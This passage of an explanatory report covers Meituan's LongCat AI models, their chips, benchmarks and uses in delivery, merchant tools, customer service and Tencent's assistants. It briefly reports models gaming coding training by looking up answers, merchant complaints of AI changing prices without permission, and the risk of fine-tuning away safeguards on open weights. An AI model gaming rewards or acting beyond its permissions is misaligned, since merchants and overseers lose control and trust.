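Meituan hasn't named its chip supplier, but Shen notes that the company used Huawei's communication library, the software that passes data between Huawei's AI chips. This is strong evidence that Huawei supplied at least some of the chips. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) adds that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX confirmed that their hardware supports the model. Those confirmations don't identify the supplier, because a chip can run a model it wasn't used to train.

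The choice of chips matters because US export controls limit China's access to the most advanced American processors. A Chinese company that can train only on Nvidia's chips may have to delay its next model when Washington changes the rules. Meituan has been adapting its software to Chinese chips since 2023, according to 王. This reduces the risk, but Meituan will still depend on its suppliers, probably Huawei above all. *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (China Economic Review, 2026) notes that the Chinese chips are also less advanced, so Meituan's engineers have to make up some of the difference in software. No cost for the training run has been published, so it is impossible to tell how much Meituan paid to rely less on American chips.

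### LongCat-2.5

Developers could try a preview of LongCat-2.5 from 25 September 2026, according to TechNode's *Meituan releases LongCat-2.5-Preview with image understanding* (2026). Meituan launched the full model on 2 November and released its parameters eight days later. LongCat-2.5 is the same size as LongCat-2.0 and mainly adds the ability to understand images.

The model turns each picture into tokens and processes them alongside the words. An encoder converts the image into numbers. The system replaces those numbers with the closest entry in a fixed codebook, encodes the remaining difference with another entry, and repeats this through several levels. Since the codes don't change, the team can prepare them before training and save scarce memory on the chips. Meituan wants the model to work from images in long coding jobs, such as building an interactive web page from a picture.

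The team also made the model cheaper to run by storing many of its numbers in 4 bits instead of 8. 秦 reports that, in Meituan's tests, each chip then handled about 40% more text, and users waited about 16% less time for the first word of an answer. The team found little loss of quality on the tasks it tested.

Meituan compared LongCat-2.5 with four American models on nine benchmarks. It came first on at least four, including web browsing and office automation, according to 快科技's *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5* (2026). Its lead on AutomationBench was small, with a score of 51.8 to Claude Opus 5's 50.3. Another of the four, LongCatClawBench, appears to be the team's own test, judging by its name, so that result deserves less weight. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, LongCat-2.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol but trailed Opus 5.

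智东西 also tried the model and found no wrong figures in a slide deck about Amazon's results, but thought some slides were overcrowded and some conclusions too confident.

### Published safety information

Meituan has published little about the safety of its two newest large models. LongCat-2.0's model card has scores for coding, search, writing, mathematics and science, but none for safety. It has no results on whether the model refuses dangerous requests, for example, or resists instructions hidden in a web page it reads. Meituan warns in the card that it has not evaluated the model for every possible use, and leaves developers to assess accuracy, safety and fairness before using it in sensitive settings.

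To build LongCat-2.5, the team first trained separate expert models in areas such as agent work and reasoning. The main model then attempted tasks from each area, and the team corrected it using the probabilities the experts assigned to each possible next token. 智东西 lists "safety defence" among the experts' areas. The phrase could mean refusing harmful requests, resisting attacks or both, and the article gives no test results for it.

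The team also tried to stop the model from cheating during training. In coding exercises, a model earns a reward when its program passes tests, so it may learn to look up the answer instead of solving the problem. Meituan cut off internet access, deleted the project's version history and cached files, and had another model review every step. These measures make the training more reliable and may make the finished model less likely to take shortcuts in real use, but they don't address how it will respond if a user asks for help with a crime.

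None of the press accounts of LongCat's leadership names a head of safety or a safety team, and the LongCat-2.0 card does not mention a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Meituan may do some of this work privately, since many companies do not publish their internal tests. But it publishes the parameters of these models, and Yicai's *美团LongCat-2.5开源* (2026) notes that anyone may train LongCat-2.5 further without asking permission. Someone could do this to weaken whatever safeguards the model has, and Meituan could not recall the copies.

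## How the models are used in delivery and local services

Meituan used algorithms to run deliveries long before it had a language model. When a customer orders lunch, a dispatch system estimates when the food will be ready and how long each nearby courier would take, then assigns the order. This is a numerical problem, whereas LongCat handles language tasks such as interpreting a vague request or answering a complaint. People call both AI. *美团外卖AI功能实测* (2026), from the Sina technology column 新浪极客前线, lists dispatch, merchant tools and fraud control among the uses of Meituan's AI. There is no public evidence that LongCat decides which courier gets an order.

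### Xiaotuan, the assistant in the app

Xiaotuan is the AI assistant in Meituan's main app. It began as a search feature, "Ask Xiaotuan", which reached the app stores on 22 January 2026, according to 证券之星's *美团App上线「问小团」AI搜索功能* (2026). On 27 July Meituan released Xiaotuan 2.0, which can also order food, call a taxi or book a table once the user confirms. 字母榜's *美团兵分两路杀入Agent大战* (2026) reports that Xiaotuan can phone restaurants that don't take bookings online.

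Reuters reported in June that earlier versions of LongCat powered the assistants in Meituan's app, but that the company had not explained how it would use LongCat-2.0 in its businesses. It is unclear which version Xiaotuan 2.0 runs on.

锦缎's *市场还在看外卖，美团已经开修下一条护城河* (2026), a very favourable commentary, describes a trial in which a user asked Xiaotuan for a table for four at six o'clock, at a restaurant serving local food within walking distance. Xiaotuan filtered Meituan's listings by distance, opening status, reviews, price and live availability, explained its choices, and made the booking after the user agreed. Without this data, a general chatbot can suggest restaurants from the web but may not know which ones are open or have a free table.

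The evidence that many customers want this is weak. *美团2026年Q3财报* (勃潺, 2026) reports that Xiaotuan's users and requests both rose by more than 60% between the May and October 2026 holidays, but Meituan gave no starting figure. The October holiday lasted seven days and the May one five, so if Meituan compared totals rather than daily averages, the two extra days alone could account for a 40% rise in requests. The figures also don't show how many requests led to an order, or how many of those orders customers would have placed anyway.

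### Testing agents on everyday errands

The Meituan LongCat Team's *VitaBench* (2025) tests AI agents on 400 tasks based on real customer requests. Of these, 100 involve delivery, 100 involve restaurants and other in-store services, 100 involve travel, and 100 combine these areas. The agents have 66 tools for searching, ordering and booking in a simulation of these services.

Another model plays the customer and reveals its requirements gradually. It mentions some only if asked, and the agent may have to work out a dietary restriction from past orders. A third model checks the conversation against a list of conditions, such as the restaurant being within 500 metres. The agent passes only if it meets every condition.

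Developers have since replaced all the models tested, so the scores are out of date. In September 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the combined tasks, completing 30.0% on average, and LongCat-Flash-Thinking came third with 24.3%. LongCat-Flash-Thinking had the highest score on in-store tasks, at 56.8%. The LongCat-Flash chat model scored 20.3% on the combined tasks, one point behind Claude Sonnet 4. The team's own report had put the chat model 1.3 points ahead earlier that month, but neither gap means much with only 100 tasks.

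The models were less reliable than their average scores suggest, which matters because a customer ordering dinner usually gives an assistant only one attempt. The testers gave each model four attempts at every task. o3 completed 61% of the combined tasks at least once, but only 6% all four times.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added users' personal tastes to the benchmark. It has 56 fictional users with more than 2,000 preferences, some of which change over time, and the clues to them are spread across old conversations, searches and orders. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average score of 50.3%, while the old LongCat-Flash chat model scored 29.8%. The researchers, several of them from Meituan, did not test LongCat-2.0. Agents often picked popular or highly rated items instead of what the particular user liked.

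Even when Chen and colleagues gave the models a correct list of each user's preferences, the Claude and DeepSeek models averaged only slightly over 50%. Meituan's order histories are valuable, but a model also has to apply preferences when they matter and ask questions when needed.

### Tools for merchants

CatPaw, or Miaoshou in Chinese, is an AI workbench that Meituan launched on the same day as Xiaotuan 2.0. A restaurant can use it to summarise daily sales, spot unusual changes and suggest what to do about them. During testing, hairdressers, pet shops and convenience stores also tried it for organising bookings and summarising reviews. 秦 reports that it runs on LongCat models and can operate a merchant's other software with permission. Customers include the tea chains Guming and Yihetang.

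By the third quarter of 2026 CatPaw had served more than 2 million merchants, according to 每日经济新闻's *美团2026年三季报* (2026). That is about one in seven of the 14.5 million merchants active on Meituan in 2024. Meituan has not explained whether "served" means regular use or a single try. A separate tool, Zhineng Zhanggui ("smart shopkeeper"), had reached about 1.3 million restaurants by September. Adding the two totals would probably count many merchants twice.

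Meituan demonstrated LongCat-2.5 on a brand that sells through several channels. The model built a profit statement for each channel. The statements showed that sales had risen 23.2% while channel profit had fallen 1.7%, so profit per yuan of sales had dropped by about a fifth. The model then suggested how to divide spending between channels, taking into account unsold stock and repeat customers.

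Those percentages describe the brand's accounts before anyone acted on the advice, so they don't measure LongCat's effect. Meituan has published no follow-up showing that the brand's profit recovered. Judging whether CatPaw helps merchants would require comparing similar shops with and without it.

新浪极客前线 mentions complaints from merchants that Meituan's AI had changed their prices without permission, though it is unclear which tool was responsible or how often this happened. A wrong price is more serious than a poor summary because the shop has to honour it or annoy a customer. The same column says Meituan's AI saved merchants 86.71 million yuan in fraudulent compensation claims over a year. Even if correct, this is less than 1% of what Meituan says it spends on AI annually. The system that caught the fraud also may not have been a language model.

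### Customer service and other staff work

Customer service is the best-documented use of LongCat. Meituan engineers described the system, WOWService, in an October 2025 paper. WOWService runs in the Meituan app and mainly handles problems after a sale, such as delivery trouble, refunds and invoices.

A main agent talks to the customer and calls on specialised agents as needed. One makes phone calls and reports back, another reads the customer's photos, and a third guesses the problem from earlier signals and asks the customer to confirm it. The main agent keeps the conversation going while they work and decides whether to use what they find.

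Meituan had previously used separate models for writing replies and choosing actions, so what a customer was told could differ from what the system did. WOWService generates the reply and any command to Meituan's software together. It also looks up business rules stored outside the model, so staff can change a refund policy within minutes without retraining it.

The engineers trained it in four stages:

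1. They continued pre-training on a mix of about 80% general text and 20% service material. A larger share of service material weakened the model's general abilities.
2. They fine-tuned it on fewer than 10,000 carefully chosen examples. These worked as well as an earlier set of more than a million, and cut the cost of this stage by 99%.
3. They showed it pairs of better and worse replies to the same message and trained it to prefer the better one.
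4. They used reinforcement learning to reward replies that offered the right solution, relied on the right rule and avoided repetition.

Much of the later training material came from the system's own conversations. The engineers kept successful ones as examples and rewrote some of the poor ones so that the model could learn from the difference.

The main results are for LongCat, though the engineers don't specify which version. They also don't define their two measures of customer satisfaction. With this training, one measure, where lower is better, fell from the base model's 52.91% to 25.38%, and the other rose from 27.21% to 52.72%. The gains show that the training worked, but not whether customers were happier than with human staff or Meituan's previous system.

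Another comparison looks more like a live trial. The engineers trained the telephone service to give warmer and more personal replies, then compared about 13,400 cases with a control group of about 13,300. The share of problems resolved rose from 46.6% to 52.0% overall, and from 38.1% to 54.5% in after-sales cases. However, the new version handled 3,589 cases about order fulfilment and the control group only 2,301, so the two groups did not receive the same mix of problems. A "queue rate" also rose from 30.0% to 34.6%. If this means more callers waited for a human, the new version may not have saved much labour.

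The engineers tested 12 models on customer-service questions, giving them no tools or access to Meituan's rules. LongCat gave a usable answer 34% of the time, compared with 45% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6. This suggests that owning the data had not yet given Meituan a better model for this work, though the company has other reasons to prefer its own.

There is less evidence about AI's effect on other staff work. By May 2025 AI was writing 52% of new code, which shows how much engineers use it, but not how much time they save or how often they have to fix the result. On a call in November 2026, Wang Xing said that AI had already improved efficiency in research and development, customer service and operations, according to 每日经济新闻's *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026). Press accounts of the call give no figures for money or working hours saved.

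### A dinner order that starts in Yuanbao

Meituan is also preparing for customers who don't open its app. On 1 June 2026 Wang announced that Xiaomei, another Meituan agent, would work with Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant. Xiaomei runs on LongCat too, according to 凤凰网科技's *美团接入微信AI生态，用户将可通过智能体调用外卖等服务* (2026). Wang described this as serving AI agents ("To A") as well as consumers and merchants.

The table shows how the companies intend an order to work, using the example of someone asking Yuanbao for a mild noodle dinner for two, delivered by seven.

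| Step | What Meituan provides | What Meituan could lose |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks Yuanbao for dinner | Nothing yet | Tencent hears the request first and could send it elsewhere |
| Yuanbao calls Xiaomei | An agent that can take the order | Tencent may keep what it knows about the user's tastes |
| Xiaomei finds a shop | Live menus, prices, reviews and delivery times | The user no longer browses Meituan's app or sees its advertisements |
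| The user confirms and pays | The final price, discounts and an order record | Tencent could ask for a share of the revenue |
| A courier delivers the meal | Couriers and the dispatch system | Very little, since Tencent has no couriers of its own |
| The user asks for a refund | Order, shop and courier records | Meituan could pay for a mistake that Yuanbao made |

Meituan is hardest to replace in the middle and at the end of this order. Yuanbao can interpret "mild noodles" on its own, but it can't check whether the shop has run out of noodles or deliver them. Meituan is weakest at the beginning, when the user has not yet chosen a supplier.

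Refunds are the least settled part of ordering through Yuanbao. If Yuanbao leaves out the word "mild" when it passes on a request, the customer may want a refund even though the shop and the courier made no mistake. Huxiu lists refunds among the open questions, along with whether customers will get the same discounts as in Meituan's app and whether stock information will be accurate.

Meituan's link to Tencent's Yuanbao has developed slowly. In mid-July Tencent was still testing Xiaomei with a limited group of users, according to *腾讯元宝打通京东购物，美团也在灰测中* (黄, 2026). Yuanbao's link to the retailer JD.com had just opened to everyone, but it only showed products and sent users to JD's mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, to order. 东方财富网's *腾讯元宝开放平台上线，美团、携程等品牌已接入* (2026) reports that Tencent opened Yuanbao to outside services on 30 October, with Meituan already connected as a "skill". It is unclear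 how much of a Meituan order a user can now complete without leaving Yuanbao. This matters a lot to Meituan, because it keeps part of its relationship with customers who are sent to its own page.

Yicai's *不让阿里通义独美，记者亲测腾讯agent召唤美团助手* (2026) describes an early test of another Tencent assistant, WorkBuddy, on 17 June, the day WeChat Pay introduced a payment card for AI agents. The reporters tried to buy a Meituan restaurant voucher. They waited about 20 minutes for a login code, which had expired by the time they used it. WorkBuddy eventually found three deals between 3.4 and 8 kilometres away and created an order, but the payment failed, nearly half an hour after they had started. It was the product's first day and it may work much better now, but the test shows how many steps two companies have to connect before an agent is quicker than an app.

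Meituan is also piloting its services in Xiaowei, the AI assistant inside WeChat, and was among the first companies to test them there in June. WeChat has more than 1.3 billion monthly users, so this could matter far more than Yuanbao. In November, Wang said the pilot was on schedule and the two companies were focused on making local services work smoothly within WeChat. He expects it to uncover new demand, but there are no published order numbers yet.

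### Who controls the point of ordering

On the same November call, Wang argued that AI creates real value only when a company combines valuable uses, good data and the ability to carry out an order from start to finish. This is too strong as a general claim about AI, because a model can help engineers write code without any delivery operation, and Meituan counts that as a benefit too.

Wang's argument is stronger for local services. ByteDance's Doubao had about 330 million monthly users in May 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *微信拉起“Agent朋友圈”、腾讯凑齐美团京东“铁三角”* (2026), but popularity alone does not deliver meals, and ByteDance does not appear to have its own delivery network. However, the WorkBuddy test suggests that Wang's list is incomplete. Meituan had the shops and the data, but the purchase still failed at payment.

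It is also unclear from Wang's argument who will keep the money. Alibaba has a popular assistant, Qianwen, as well as its own shopping, payment and delivery services, so it can offer everything on Wang's list without Meituan. Tencent needs partners, but JD.com also joined the first WeChat tests and plans to offer food delivery there, so Tencent has an alternative if it can't agree on terms with Meituan.

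Meituan still has considerable bargaining power. 每日经济新闻 reports that Meituan kept more than half of all food-delivery orders even at the height of the price war. An assistant without Meituan would therefore offer much less choice. Small neighbourhood businesses, which make up over 80% of its restaurants, are unlikely to build their own agents, and Tencent can reach them more easily through Meituan than one by one.

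Large chains are a greater risk to Meituan. In June, Alibaba opened Qianwen to other companies' agents, and KFC, Luckin Coffee and Mixue began testing theirs. A customer could then order from KFC through Qianwen without Meituan choosing the restaurant or showing an advertisement. Meituan might still deliver the food, since several AI assistants already connect to its errand service, but it would earn only a delivery fee.

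The profit on a delivery is often a fraction of a yuan, so even a small commission to Tencent could wipe it out. Zhuang Shuai, a retail consultant quoted by 每日经济新闻, expects Tencent and Alibaba to compete increasingly over who controls the user's decision. Much of Meituan's profit comes from restaurants that pay to appear prominently when people are choosing what to eat.

This is why Huxiu's criticism that Meituan's consumer AI has "products, no scale" matters. If people normally used Xiaotuan to decide on dinner, Meituan could treat Yuanbao and WeChat as useful extras. A 60% rise from an undisclosed base doesn't show that this is happening. However, Meituan's ordinary app already has hundreds of millions of customers, who may see no reason to chat with an assistant when they can reorder a meal in a few taps. In that case, low use of Xiaotuan would be disappointing but not dangerous, as long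 as customers didn't start using another company's assistant.

An order through Yuanbao helps Meituan if the customer would otherwise have cooked or ordered through Alibaba. If the customer would have used Meituan's app anyway, Meituan gains no additional order and may have to share the revenue with Tencent. Neither Meituan nor Tencent has published figures that separate the two kinds of order.
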